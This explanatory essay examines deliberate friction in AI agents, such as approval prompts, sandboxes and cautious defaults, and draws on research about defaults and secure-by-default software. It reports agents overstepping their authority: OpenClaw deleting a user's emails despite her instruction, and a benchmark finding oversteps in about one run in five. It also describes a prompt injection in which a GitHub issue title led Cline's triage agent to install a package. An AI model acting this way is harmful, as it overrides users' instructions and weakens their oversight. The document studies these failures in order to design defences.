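# Deliberate friction as a safety control in AI agents

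## What is deliberate friction in an AI agent, and what is it meant to prevent?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to do things like run commands on a computer, send messages or spend money. Deliberate friction is effort, delay or an extra decision that a developer adds to make a risky use of the agent less likely. Examples include a box that asks the user to allow or deny a command, and a network connection that stays off until the user finds the setting to turn it on. Developers sell agents as able to work unattended, and friction takes away some of that benefit.

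### Where friction can enter

An agent works in a loop. The user states a goal, and the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request such as "delete this message" or "run this script". The model cannot execute the call itself, so an ordinary program called a harness executes it and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model works from. The model then writes the next call, and so on until it produces a final answer or reaches a limit. Because the harness executes the calls, a developer can make it ask a person to allow or deny an action first, whatever the model has written. This request is called an approval prompt.

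Friction can also come before the loop starts. At setup, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may stay in read-only mode until the user explicitly trusts the folder, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Default settings can also add friction. For example, Codex starts with network access off when it runs on a user's own machine. Developers can also withhold whole powers through a staged unlock, which gives a user or group more agent powers only after time, experience, identity checks or a safety review.

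A user can get past friction with some effort, but cannot get past a hard barrier. Whether a control is friction or a barrier depends on who can change the settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a bypass mode that turns off approval prompts. A programmer working alone can enable this mode with a startup option, but if a company's administrator disables it centrally, the same programmer faces a barrier. Similarly, a sandbox enforces limits on the files, networks and accounts an agent can reach, but the person at the keyboard can often switch it off.

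A written instruction such as "Ask me before you delete anything" only adds text to the agent's context. It doesn't make the harness wait, so it is neither friction nor a barrier.

### An instruction without a gate

In February 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails from the main inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs (TechBriefly, 2026). OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer. Yue had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, but on the real one it started deleting emails and her messages ordering it to stop had no effect. She said she had to run to her Mac mini to stop it (Krebs on Security, 2026).

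The likely cause is compaction, in which the harness replaces older material with a summary when a session outgrows the amount of text the model can take in at once. The real inbox was much larger than the test one, and Yue's instruction seems to have been lost during compaction. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she called it a "rookie mistake" to use the same written guardrails for a full inbox as for a test one. When asked afterwards whether it remembered the instruction, the agent answered that it did and had violated it, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). That answer is weak evidence about the cause, because Yue's question had just put the instruction back into the context.

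With an enforced approval prompt, the harness would have held the first deletion until Yue pressed a button, regardless of what remained in the model's context. She would still have had to read the prompt. Anthropic documents the same weakness in Claude Code. Its automated reviewer, a second model that checks proposed actions, treats a limit stated in conversation, such as "don't push", as a reason to block. But it rereads that limit from the transcript at every check, so compaction can erase it. Anthropic tells users who want a hard guarantee to add a deny rule, a saved setting that blocks matching actions in every mode.

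### Four harms

Yue's case is an example of overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised. It counts as a plain mistake because no attacker is involved and the user means well. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often overreach happens. Researchers from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority and expanded them into 286 tasks, each specifying the user's instruction, what would count as finishing, and which actions would overstep. In one task, the user lets the agent consult a programming forum about an error, and the agent posts sensitive code there under the user's name. The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs.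 Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% for the best combination of model and settings to 26.6% for the worst.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as one delegated task in five, which is too strong a claim about everyday use. They built the tasks from situations already known to tempt agents, and nobody has a comparable count for ordinary work. However, they counted only the oversteps they had listed in advance, so the agents may have committed others. They also deliberately left out access controls that would have blocked the forbidden actions. The figure therefore reflects how agents behave on tempting tasks when only the wording of a request restrains them, which is roughly the problem friction is meant to address.

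Several results bear on where friction should go. Overall, agents overstepped about as often at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high (19.1%). In 87 matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped more under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under hidden malicious instructions (17.6%), so a control that looks only for attackers would miss much of the overstepping. Over a third of overstepping came in tasks where it did no direct harm to safety or privacy, and prompts reserved for dangerous-looking commands would probably let much of that through. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, against 21.6% for the rest. The gap remained after adjustment for model, harness, effort and subject area, but it is only an association, since the agents chose when to ask. The simulated user also refused every out-of-bounds proposal, which a tired person might not do.

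The second harm is prompt injection, in which content the agent reads contains hidden instructions meant to turn it against its user. Krebs on Security describes a January 2026 attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant. Cline's developers used an agent to sort incoming bug reports, and anyone with an account on the code-hosting site GitHub could trigger it by filing one. An attacker filed a report whose title contained an instruction to install a package, then exploited further flaws to get malicious code into an official release. That release installed OpenClaw on thousands of machines without their owners' consent. An approval prompt before the package installation might have stopped the first step, but the workflow ran unattended, so nobody would have been there to answer it. Narrow defaults look more promising. The programmer Simon Willison has pointed out that an attacker can steal data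 when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A default that withholds any one of these prevents that combination.

An unsafe configuration can cause harm even when the model behaves correctly. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet, where a stranger could read the agent's passwords and months of private messages. Approval prompts would not prevent this, because the intruder never goes through the agent's loop. Friction would have to be built into the setup process or the defaults. For example, the control page could stay off the public internet unless the owner takes several steps to expose it.

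The last harm is misuse by the user. Amazon's cloud division reported in February 2026 that a Russian-speaking attacker of limited skill had used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 FortiGate security appliances in at least 55 countries within five weeks. Such an attacker will approve every confirmation prompt, so only friction that comes before access to a capability, such as an identity check or a staged unlock, has much chance of hindering them. Amazon also noted that the attacker moved on to less protected targets when a network was well defended. Extra effort may therefore deter such attackers, though in this case the victims, not the AI companies, had set up the defenses.

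### What products offer now

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let users limit what the agent can reach, 15 ask for approval while the agent runs, and 14 let users write policies for it. By their count, none relied on a model to judge whether an action fits the user's intent, and they took this as evidence that people cannot be removed from the loop. That finding is already out of date. Claude Code now starts interactive sessions in a mode where a second model reviews actions in the user's place, and Codex offers something similar as an option.

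Both products let the user choose among four broad arrangements.

| Arrangement | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | Manual mode: a prompt before most file edits, shell commands and network requests | "Untrusted" policy: a prompt before any command outside a trusted set |
| Allow rules | Saved settings let a class of actions run without a prompt | Rules open named network domains; work inside the project folder needs no prompt by default |
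| Automated review | Auto mode: a second model allows or blocks actions | Auto-review: a reviewer agent handles eligible requests that would otherwise go to the user |
| Bypass | No routine prompts or safety checks; a few destructive deletions still trigger one | No prompts and no sandbox |

OpenAI and Anthropic put friction in different places. In OpenAI's Codex, the sandbox limits what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy sets when it must ask. In the usual preset, Codex works freely inside the project folder and needs approval, by default from the user, only to leave the folder or use the network. Claude Code's Manual mode puts prompts on the actions themselves, but Anthropic has made it easy to leave. When auto mode is available, the prompt for a shell command includes an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration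 for US health-privacy law still start in Manual. Claude Code also has intermediate settings. One allows file edits without a prompt but keeps other prompts, another has the agent plan before it changes anything, and a third blocks any action that would have needed a prompt.

Even bypass mode has some friction. A Claude Code user must enable it when starting the program and accept responsibility in a warning dialog that appears only the first time. The startup options in Claude Code and Codex both have "dangerously" in their names, although OpenAI also provides the shorter name "yolo" for its option. Anthropic offers no protection against prompt injection in this mode and advises using it only in isolated environments.

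Office workers and consumers face the same choices, described in milder language. In September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, assistants in ChatGPT that keep working between conversations, each with a computer of its own. Users define what a dot may do by itself and can add custom rules, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television has become cheaper since the user bought it, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Since 2 December a dot can also sign in to websites with saved passwords after the user agrees, and it stays signed in until the session expires, as Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains. That one approval covers whatever the dot does on the site during the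 session, unless another rule or check applies. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, until 18 November 2026 dots were off in eligible enterprise workspaces unless an administrator enabled them. They are now on unless an administrator refuses.

### The case for and the case against

People who favour friction argue that the user knows things the model does not. Whether it is safe to delete every temporary file in a folder depends on how that person works, which the request seldom spells out. Wang and colleagues argue that a second model cannot fill this gap, because it judges by the same vague request and an attacker may be able to manipulate it too. OpenAI's alignment researchers add that a main agent trained to complete the task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. They use this point to argue for a separate reviewer agent, but it supports a human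 check just as well. Answering an approval prompt also takes only seconds, while the harm from a deleted database or a published password may be irreversible.

But friction also burdens users, as Wang and colleagues describe. A single request to restructure a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts in Claude Code's ask-every-time mode, and people become "OK-button machines". These prompts take time on every task and may protect very little. They can even leave the user worse off, because each click on "always allow" widens the agent's permissions, and no product that Wang and colleagues studied has a principled way of narrowing them again. Friction also slows the careful majority of users, whose agents would have done nothing wrong. An agent that stops at midnight to ask a question does no more work until someone answers, so a user who wants the work done by morning has good reason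 to turn the questions off.

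## Do people keep the settings they are given?

People often leave a setting as they find it, even when one click would change it. Developers rely on this when they ship an agent with its riskier powers off until the user turns them on, an arrangement called opt-in. Under opt-out, the powers are on unless the user refuses them. Most research on defaults concerns pensions, organ donation and shopping, where people face the choice once or a few times, whereas an agent user may run into the same setting twenty times a day.

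### Why defaults stick

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, group the explanations under three headings: ease, endorsement and endowment.

Ease means that staying with the default takes less effort than leaving it. The harder it is to switch, the more people we would expect to stay. Chile once made it harder to opt out of organ donation. People had been able to opt out by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, but the change required them to supply a notarised statement.

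Effort can lead people to keep an agent's default settings or to change them. Someone who never needs the agent to go online has no reason to look for the network switch, so it stays off. But a programmer whose agent has to download software every hour is interrupted each time, and could end the interruptions with a minute in the settings menu. If effort determines whether people keep a default, they will keep cautious defaults for permissions they seldom need and change them for permissions they need daily.

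Endorsement means that people read the default as advice from whoever chose it, and they follow it less when they distrust them. A new user may well take a default of "off" as the developer's warning that a capability is risky. The developer can also undercut that warning. For instance, an approval prompt in Claude Code offers to switch the user to auto mode, which the user could easily read as a recommendation to stop answering prompts.

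Endowment is the tendency to treat what one already has as the reference point, combined with loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A user whose agent has never sent an email without being asked gives up nothing by leaving that power off, but would feel its removal as a loss after relying on it for a month. So a developer should find it easier to start with a power off and relax the default later than to start with it on and take it away. OpenAI's dots are now on by default in eligible enterprise workspaces, so it would be harder to switch that default back to off.

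To test these explanations, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two coders rate how strongly each one would apply in each default study, given the study's design. Defaults had larger effects in studies that scored high on endorsement or endowment, but the score for ease made no difference. This is only weak evidence against effort as a cause, because the coders judged from written descriptions and the experimenters had rarely varied how hard it was to switch.

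### Pensions, organ donors and app tracking

In the best-known pension study, published in 2001, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea compared new employees at a large US company before and after a change in its 401(k), a workplace retirement plan. Employees originally had to sign up, but from April 1998 the company enrolled new ones automatically unless they declined. About 86% of the automatically enrolled group took part, compared with 49% of those who had joined the year before. The default also affected how much people saved. Most of the new group stayed at the preset contribution of 3% of pay, a rate that few employees had picked for themselves.

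Decision researchers Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein reported an even larger gap for organ donation in 2003. They asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to confirm or change their donor status. The share who agreed to be donors was 42% when the default was not to donate and 82% when the default was to donate. Switching took one mouse click, so physical effort can explain little of the difference. A third group had to choose with no default, and 79% of them agreed. The default of not donating therefore pulled people away from what they would have chosen if made to decide.

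Johnson and Goldstein found the same pattern in European organ donor registers. Between 4% and 28% of people counted as consenting in four opt-in countries, compared with 86% to almost 100% in seven opt-out countries. Part of that gap arises because opt-out countries count everyone who has never thought about the matter as consenting. But when the Netherlands, a country of under 16 million people, sent out more than 12 million letters in 1998 asking people to sign up, its consent rate did not change.

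Until April 2021, an iPhone app could read the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets companies follow one person from app to app, unless the owner had found the setting that blocked it. Apple then required every app to ask first, through a prompt with one button to allow tracking and another to refuse it. Analytics firms' estimates of how many people accepted varied, but most were below half. Meta told investors in February 2022 that Apple's changes would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year.

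Apple's prompt is an imperfect test of defaults because neither button is preselected and the user has to pick one. This makes it closer to Johnson and Goldstein's third group than to their opt-in group. The incentives also differ, because a person who refuses tracking loses almost nothing visible, whereas a person who refuses an agent network access may get a worse answer within the minute. Apple's experience is therefore good evidence that people will refuse a permission that mainly benefits someone else, but much weaker evidence of how they treat permissions they want for their own benefit.

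### When researchers measure the outcome

Pension defaults raise retirement saving far less than enrolment figures suggest. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine US firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. It compared 62,430 employees who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. The policies appeared to raise saving by 2.6% of income when the study projected from first-year contributions and assumed, as earlier research had found, that 85% of people would accept the yearly increases. The estimate fell to 0.6% of income when the study used the increases people actually accepted and five years of contributions, and accounted for the employer money people forfeit by leaving early and the cash they withdraw when they change jobs.

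Several of these losses are specific to pensions, such as the 42% of balances that people cash out when they leave an employer. But two are directly relevant to defaults in general.

First, employees who had to sign up for themselves raised their contributions faster than those whom the firm had enrolled, which closed much of the gap. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* includes a graph of participation at one company. Among employees who had to opt in, participation was about 25% after one month, 55% after two, and 80% after 20 months. The default's effect would therefore have looked much larger if measured in the second month than two years later.

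Second, people opt out of defaults that are too demanding. In a wider group of 21 firms, only 43% of employees accepted the first automatic increase in contributions, and 29% accepted the third. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* (Beshears, Guo and colleagues) studied a plan with a far higher starting contribution than usual. A year after joining, only a quarter of employees were still on that default rate.

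Choi and colleagues studied only nine firms, and employees elsewhere accept the yearly increases more often, at around 60% in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. When the researchers used Vanguard's rates instead, their estimate of the combined effect of both policies rose from 0.8% to 1.1% of income, which is still well short of the early projections.

In organ donation, too, defaults affect registration more than results. Johnson and Goldstein analysed actual donors from 1991 to 2001, adjusting for religion, education and transplant facilities, and estimated that an opt-out default raised donation by 16%, from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people. Another team, using a wider set of countries for 1999 alone, estimated a rise of 56%. Either increase could save many lives, but both are much smaller than the increase in consent rates, which are several times higher under an opt-out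 default. Families may object, doctors may hesitate to rely on a default, and hospitals need staff and equipment to recover organs in time. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a review of opt-out policies, treats the default as one factor among many and recommends that governments also invest in medical infrastructure.

An active choice may also carry more weight than a default. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite figures for 2010 to 2012 from New England, where people had to opt in to organ donation. Hospitals recovered organs from medically suitable potential donors 32 to 44 percentage points more often when the person had registered. Registration may not be the whole cause, because registered people probably differ from others in ways that also affect their families' decisions. But a signature gives a grieving family much better evidence of what the person wanted than the absence of a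 refusal does.

For agents, the number of users who leave a power off corresponds to the consent rate. The outcome that matters is how many deleted inboxes, stolen passwords or unwanted purchases the default prevents. If the users who leave network access off are mostly those whose agents would never have used it, many users could keep the default and it would still prevent very little harm.

### How large is the effect on average?

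Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets on defaults, with 73,675 participants in total, and found an average effect (Cohen's d) of 0.68. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. For yes-or-no choices, people chose an option 27 percentage points more often, on average, when they had to opt out of it than when they had to opt in. The effect varied widely between datasets. It was clearly positive in 46, clearly negative in two, and not significant in the other ten. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and less well for environmental choices.

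Publication bias can distort averages like this one, because studies with positive results are more likely to be published than those with null results. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for it and found that, if anything, large effects were missing, but they warn that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much.

The argument over publication bias intensified in 2022, when it turned to nudges in general. A nudge is any change in how options are presented that leaves all of them open, so the term covers reminders, labels and smaller plates as well as defaults. Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications on nudges and found an average effect of d = 0.43. Within months, in "No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias", Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for that bias and got 0.04. Szászi and colleagues got almost exactly zero.

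Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that both of these corrections assume the true effects of different nudges form a bell curve. About 91% of the published estimates are positive, most of them small and a few very large. A bell curve centred near zero can fit that pattern only if a great many nudges backfired and nobody published the results. The data fit equally well with a distribution in which most nudges do little, some do a lot and hardly any backfire. Even in the critics' own models, the true effects in the intended direction average 0.26 or 0.44.

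This is a fair criticism of the headline "no evidence", but it offers little reassurance about a new nudge. The average of the positive effects is bound to be positive, and a developer cannot know in advance whether a particular nudge will be among them. The corrections for publication bias also depend on how researchers behave before they submit a paper. Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, modelled p-hacking, in which researchers adjust an analysis until its result counts as statistically significant. They estimate, on evidence they call suggestive, that p-hacking may have offset up to 54% of the bias from selective publication in the nudge data, because small adjustments get modest results published that would otherwise have been left out.

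Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) avoided the problem of missing studies by obtaining every trial from two US nudge units, teams that test such interventions for government agencies. Across 126 trials with more than 23 million participants, the average nudge raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in published academic trials. According to the research-methods blog Data Colada, the academic average falls to 6.4 points when one paper is excluded. That paper reported that telling shoppers organic and ordinary bananas cost the same tripled the organic share, from 25% to 76%, but the experimenters had not assigned shoppers to the comparison group at random.

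DellaVigna and Linos left defaults out of their main analysis, and the nudge units had tried only two, both in a single trial. The gap between 8.7 and 1.4 percentage points, which people often cite as a reason to doubt defaults, therefore reflects smaller effects from reminders, simpler letters and comparisons with the neighbours. It is a good reason to discount academic estimates in general, but it doesn't show how much to discount the estimate for defaults.

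Newer reviews have not settled the question. Hu and colleagues (2025) pooled 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. According to the review *Emotion Beyond Bias*, they found an average effect size (d) of 0.27, which fell to almost nothing after they corrected for the tendency of small studies to show larger effects. They note that this correction can overshoot. Nudges that change the structure of a decision, which include defaults, had the largest average effect at 0.40, compared with 0.23 for nudges that supply information, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

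A nudge's average effect can be a poor guide to its effect in a new setting. *Enhancing goals of care discussions*, a 2026 meta-analysis, examined nudges that encourage doctors to talk with patients about what they want from treatment. On average, the nudges roughly quadrupled the odds of such a conversation. But the prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall, ran from 0.37 to 46.74, so a hospital that copied the idea could see the odds fall by more than half or rise about 47-fold. Most of the underlying studies also had serious weaknesses.

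Defaults change what people choose, probably more than reminders or information do, but nobody can predict the size of the effect in a new product from a published average.

### From pension savers to agent users

A pension saver makes a dull decision about the distant future and may not think about it again for years. Heavy users of agents, by contrast, know what they want the agent to do and find out immediately when a default stops it. Research summarised in *Emotion Beyond Bias* found that a nudge's effect depends on whether the person already wanted the option it favours, and a programmer who chose an agent to work faster does not want the slow setting.

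Defaults also matter less when people have time to think. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports four experiments in which defaults had their largest effect when people had to decide quickly. With more time, the advantage was trivial or absent. Someone hurrying through an installation will probably accept the default settings, but they will have many calmer occasions to reconsider over the following weeks, and every interruption is a reason to do so. The catch-up among pension savers took well over a year, but it could take a week with a setting that gets in the way every day.

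A default of "off" should therefore protect three groups better than it protects heavy users: people who try an agent occasionally, people who don't yet know what its settings mean, and people who never need the power being restricted. The last group is easy to overlook because the default doesn't inconvenience them. For example, an office worker who uses an agent to summarise documents doesn't need it to send messages. If that power stays off, a prompt injection in one of the documents cannot make the agent send any.

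Developers might try to strengthen a weak default with a message, such as a note that most users leave the power off, but the evidence for such messages is poor. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* pooled 89 studies and found that telling people what others do had a small effect on health behaviour, but the effect disappeared after correction for publication bias.

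Designers may do better to plan for people who reject the default setting. The employees who rejected a 12% pension contribution could choose 6% and go on saving. If users give up on an agent's strictest setting and bypass mode is the easiest alternative, they lose every protection at once. A slightly looser default that most people accept may then prevent more harm than a strict one they abandon. No one has tested this with agents, but the pension results make it a reasonable guess.

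The pension studies apply better to company-wide settings. An administrator decides once for thousands of employees, seldom sees the interruptions that follow, and may well take the vendor's default as advice on what is normal. All three explanations for default effects imply that the vendor's choice is likely to last, whether it is cautious or permissive.

Developers could measure much of this themselves by randomly assigning new users to start with a power switched on or off, then comparing the two groups after a week and again after six months. They would need to compare harmful actions and finished work as well as how many users have the power on. Without the six-month check, a developer could easily mistake a few days' delay in switching the power on for lasting protection.

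## Have secure defaults made ordinary software safer?

Makers of ordinary software have tightened risky defaults many times, and some have measured the effects. They rarely used a comparison group, and most of the numbers come from companies with a commercial interest. Even so, this evidence covers years of real use and real attacks, which laboratory studies of defaults do not.

### The principle

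A product is secure by default when its important protections come switched on, at no extra charge, and the customer has to act to loosen them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its foreign partners set out the idea in *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023). They expanded it in October 2023, in guidance also published as the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Overview*, and stated that it applies to AI software too.

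Many vendors shipped products with protections off and published a "hardening guide", a list of settings for the customer to tighten. The agencies object that customers often don't know the guide exists or lack the expertise to follow it. They want vendors to write "loosening guides" instead, which explain in plain language the risk of turning off each protection.

Some of the agencies' advice amounts to deliberate friction. They want multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, to be on by default for administrators, with the choice to opt out. Administrators who opt out should see repeated warnings, like a car's seatbelt chime, and might lose key features until they enrol. The agencies also want to avoid alert fatigue, but they don't say how often a warning can repeat before people start ignoring it. They would rather have fewer settings,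 with the secure option built in. They ask manufacturers to measure the results in the field and publish them.

### Microsoft blocks macros from the internet

A macro is a small program stored inside a document. For years, Office opened downloaded documents with macros off but showed a banner with an "Enable content" button, and criminals wrote documents that urged people to press it. In 2022 Microsoft removed the button for files with the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to downloads. The new banner only links to an explanation, according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*. To run the macros, a user has to open the file's properties and tick a box marked "Unblock".

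Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* found that criminals' use of macro-enabled email attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. In 2023, IBM saw 93% less spam carrying macro-enabled documents than in 2022, and almost none after March.

Proofpoint's figure is harder to interpret because the period it covers ended before the block began reaching Office's main release channel, which Microsoft dates to 27 July 2022. Some companies got the block only in January 2023. Criminals may have been preparing for the change, which Microsoft had announced in February 2022. Microsoft had also announced limits on an older type of Excel macro in October 2021. A single gang can also affect the numbers. Proofpoint attributes a jump in March 2022 to the group behind the Emotet malware.

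Attackers soon switched to other file types. A downloaded disk image or compressed archive carried the Mark of the Web, but a document inside it did not, so criminals put their documents in these containers. Campaigns using containers and Windows shortcut files rose by nearly 175% over the period Proofpoint studied. NCSC Ireland (2022), the Irish government's cybersecurity centre, also concluded that the macro changes had forced criminals to alter their tactics. Its confirmation is useful because, unlike Proofpoint, it sells no security products.

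Microsoft addressed part of the container problem in November 2022, and prominent criminal groups used disk images much less afterwards, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft's decision to block macros*. They tried web-page attachments and PDFs, and one group used as many as six methods in a month. Several groups moved to files for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, in early 2023. That wave ended around the time Microsoft blocked dangerous files embedded in OneNote documents. IBM found criminals relying more and more on links and PDFs. Ordinary business depends on these, so a default can't block them wholesale the way it can block a feature that few people need from strangers.

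It is much harder to tell whether total harm fell. Trend Micro's *Email Threat Landscape Report* recorded 32% fewer known malware files in email in 2022 and attributed the drop to the macro block. A year later the company's count rose by 3,079%, largely because phishing links inside attachments counted as malicious files. An Office file can be dangerous without a macro, so the rise reported in ITPro's *Number of attacks using Microsoft Office files surges in 2023* does not necessarily contradict the decline. IBM saw more documents exploiting an Office flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2017, which attackers sent in the hope that some companies had never installed the patch. All these figures count what attackers sent, not how many computers they infected.

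By 2025 many attackers had stopped relying on documents. Microsoft (2025) describes a technique called ClickFix, in which attackers trick people into copying malicious code and pasting it into their own computers. The victim runs the code directly, so Office has no file to block. SC Media, reporting Microsoft's data, put ClickFix at 47% of initial break-ins, ahead of phishing at 35%. An attacker who can persuade someone to paste a command could probably also persuade them to approve one in an agent's approval prompt.

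Microsoft (2026) found that malware made up only 4–6% of malicious email payloads between April and June 2026, while attempts to steal sign-in details made up the rest. The macro block and better detection probably both contributed to the decline in malware.

### Google turns on two-step verification

Two-step verification, Google's version of multi-factor authentication, can use a tap on the owner's phone as the second proof of identity. Google encouraged people to enrol for years before it began enrolling them automatically in 2021. Fortune (2021) reported that Google planned to add 150 million accounts by the end of that year and had told YouTube creators to turn the feature on by 1 November or lose access to their channels.

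In February 2022, Guemmy Kim, Google's director of account security, wrote in *Making you safer with 2SV* that Google had enrolled over 150 million people in two-step verification and seen a 50% decrease in compromised accounts "among those users".

That wording suggests a comparison of the same accounts before and after enrolment, but SC Media and 9to5Google understood it as a comparison between enrolled and unenrolled accounts. If they were right, the two groups probably differed from the start. HotHardware's *Google Claims Forcing 2FA On 150M User Accounts Led To 50 Percent* (2022) reports that Google enrolled accounts that were already suitably configured. Their owners may also have been more careful in other ways. Attackers who failed against enrolled accounts could also have moved on to unenrolled ones, which would widen the gap without making users as a whole safer. A before-and-after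 comparison would avoid the difference between groups, but attacks could have fallen for unrelated reasons. Google didn't disclose how many accounts attackers had compromised, as Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* noted, so outsiders can't check either reading.

Microsoft puts the benefit of modern multi-factor authentication at more than 99%, far higher than Google's figure. The two figures may be compatible, because over 97% of the identity attacks Microsoft sees are attempts to guess passwords, which a second step easily defeats, while Google's figure concerns accounts that attackers took over. Microsoft's figure also measures how well the method works once an account has it. Developers need to know what happens when they turn it on for people who never asked for it, and Google's figure is closer to measuring that.

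Attackers adapted here too. Some steal the token that keeps a person signed in, so they need neither the password nor the second step. Others rented Tycoon2FA, a phishing service built to get past two-step verification, which accounted for an average of 15.1 million messages a month in the second half of 2025. Microsoft led an operation against the service's infrastructure in March 2026, and by June the volume had fallen by 92%. Microsoft says no other service has replaced it at a similar scale. Users didn't have to configure or approve anything, so going after attackers' tools may be an easier way to get some of the protection people expect from friction.

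### MongoDB closes the network

Older versions of MongoDB, a widely used database program, did not force the owner to set an administrator password. *MongoDB improves security amid new wave of ransom-attacks* (Paganini, 2017) calls this bad practice but not necessarily a significant risk when the database sits behind a company's firewall. On a machine open to the internet, strangers could log in to a database without a password. Around the start of 2017, attackers wiped more than 33,000 databases within weeks and left ransom notes, according to SecurityWeek's *MongoDB Tightens Security Amid New Database Attacks*.

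After another wave of attacks that September, MongoDB changed the default in version 3.6. Its technology chief explained in The Next Web's *MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database ransomware by default* (2017) that the database now accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, unless the owner turns on networking. The same default would have protected the OpenClaw users whose control pages strangers could open from the internet.

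Ottenheimer (2017), who led product security at MongoDB, presented the release as "safe by default". The reasoning is sound, because a remote attacker can't log in to a database that refuses outside connections. But many owners need outside connections and will turn them back on, so a count of exposed databases before and after the change would be better evidence.

A report in MongoDB's issue tracker complained that the upgrade notes told owners how to turn network access back on but didn't first warn them to set up passwords. An owner who followed the notes could end up as exposed as before. MongoDB's *IP Binding* now warns owners to make sure that only trusted networks can reach the database. An agent developer who ships network access switched off faces the same problem, because the safety of people who need it will depend on the instructions for turning it on.

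### Windows Vista puts pressure on programmers

Microsoft designed one of the best-known approval prompts partly to change how other companies wrote software. Before Windows Vista came out in 2007, most people used Windows with full administrator rights, and programmers came to write software that needed those rights even for trivial tasks such as saving a user's preferences. These programs failed on restricted accounts, which gave people another reason to keep using administrator accounts.

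Vista's User Account Control (UAC) ran every program with restricted rights, even for an administrator. When a program needed to change the system, the screen dimmed and the user had to allow or cancel the change. A programmer could spare customers this interruption by rewriting the program to work without the extra rights.

In the 2009 article *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control*, Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, maintains that security was never the prompt's primary purpose. Microsoft mainly wanted people to work with restricted rights, so that programmers would have to write software that worked with those rights. Without the prompt, people would have had to switch to an administrator account for some tasks, and most would have kept using that account.

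Microsoft's figures suggest that the pressure worked. *User Account Control*, a 2008 post by Fathi, the vice president in charge of the core of Windows, reports that 775,312 different programs triggered prompts in Vista's first months. By August 2008 the number had fallen 78%, to 168,149. The share of sessions (logon to logoff, up to 24 hours) with at least one prompt fell from 50% to 33%.

These data came from users who had agreed to share them, and Microsoft had no group of Vista users without UAC for comparison. People also install more software when a computer is new, as Fathi acknowledges, so prompts would have become less frequent anyway. That probably explains part of the decline, but is unlikely to explain a 78% fall in the number of programs.

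Microsoft was slower than outside programmers to fix its software. Windows itself caused about 40% of all prompts. Its components accounted for 17 of the 50 most frequent prompts in the original Vista and 29 after the first major update, partly because outside programmers had fixed their own programs.

The prompt was less impressive as a check on dangerous changes. Home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after the update. Most requests presumably came from programs they wanted, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But in a Microsoft lab study, only 13% of participants could say specifically why a prompt had appeared, and Fathi worried that people were clicking out of habit.

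Windows 7 kept UAC in 2009 but prompted users less often. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* explains that the new default no longer interrupted people who changed Windows settings, and mainly prompted for requests from other companies' programs. Microsoft let many Windows components gain administrator rights without a prompt and redesigned some tasks so that they didn't need those rights. Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control* lists installing updates and drivers from Windows Update among the tasks that no longer triggered a prompt. Computerworld reported that Microsoft promised 29% fewer prompts overall. Users could also use a slider to choose among four levels, the lowest of which turned UAC off.

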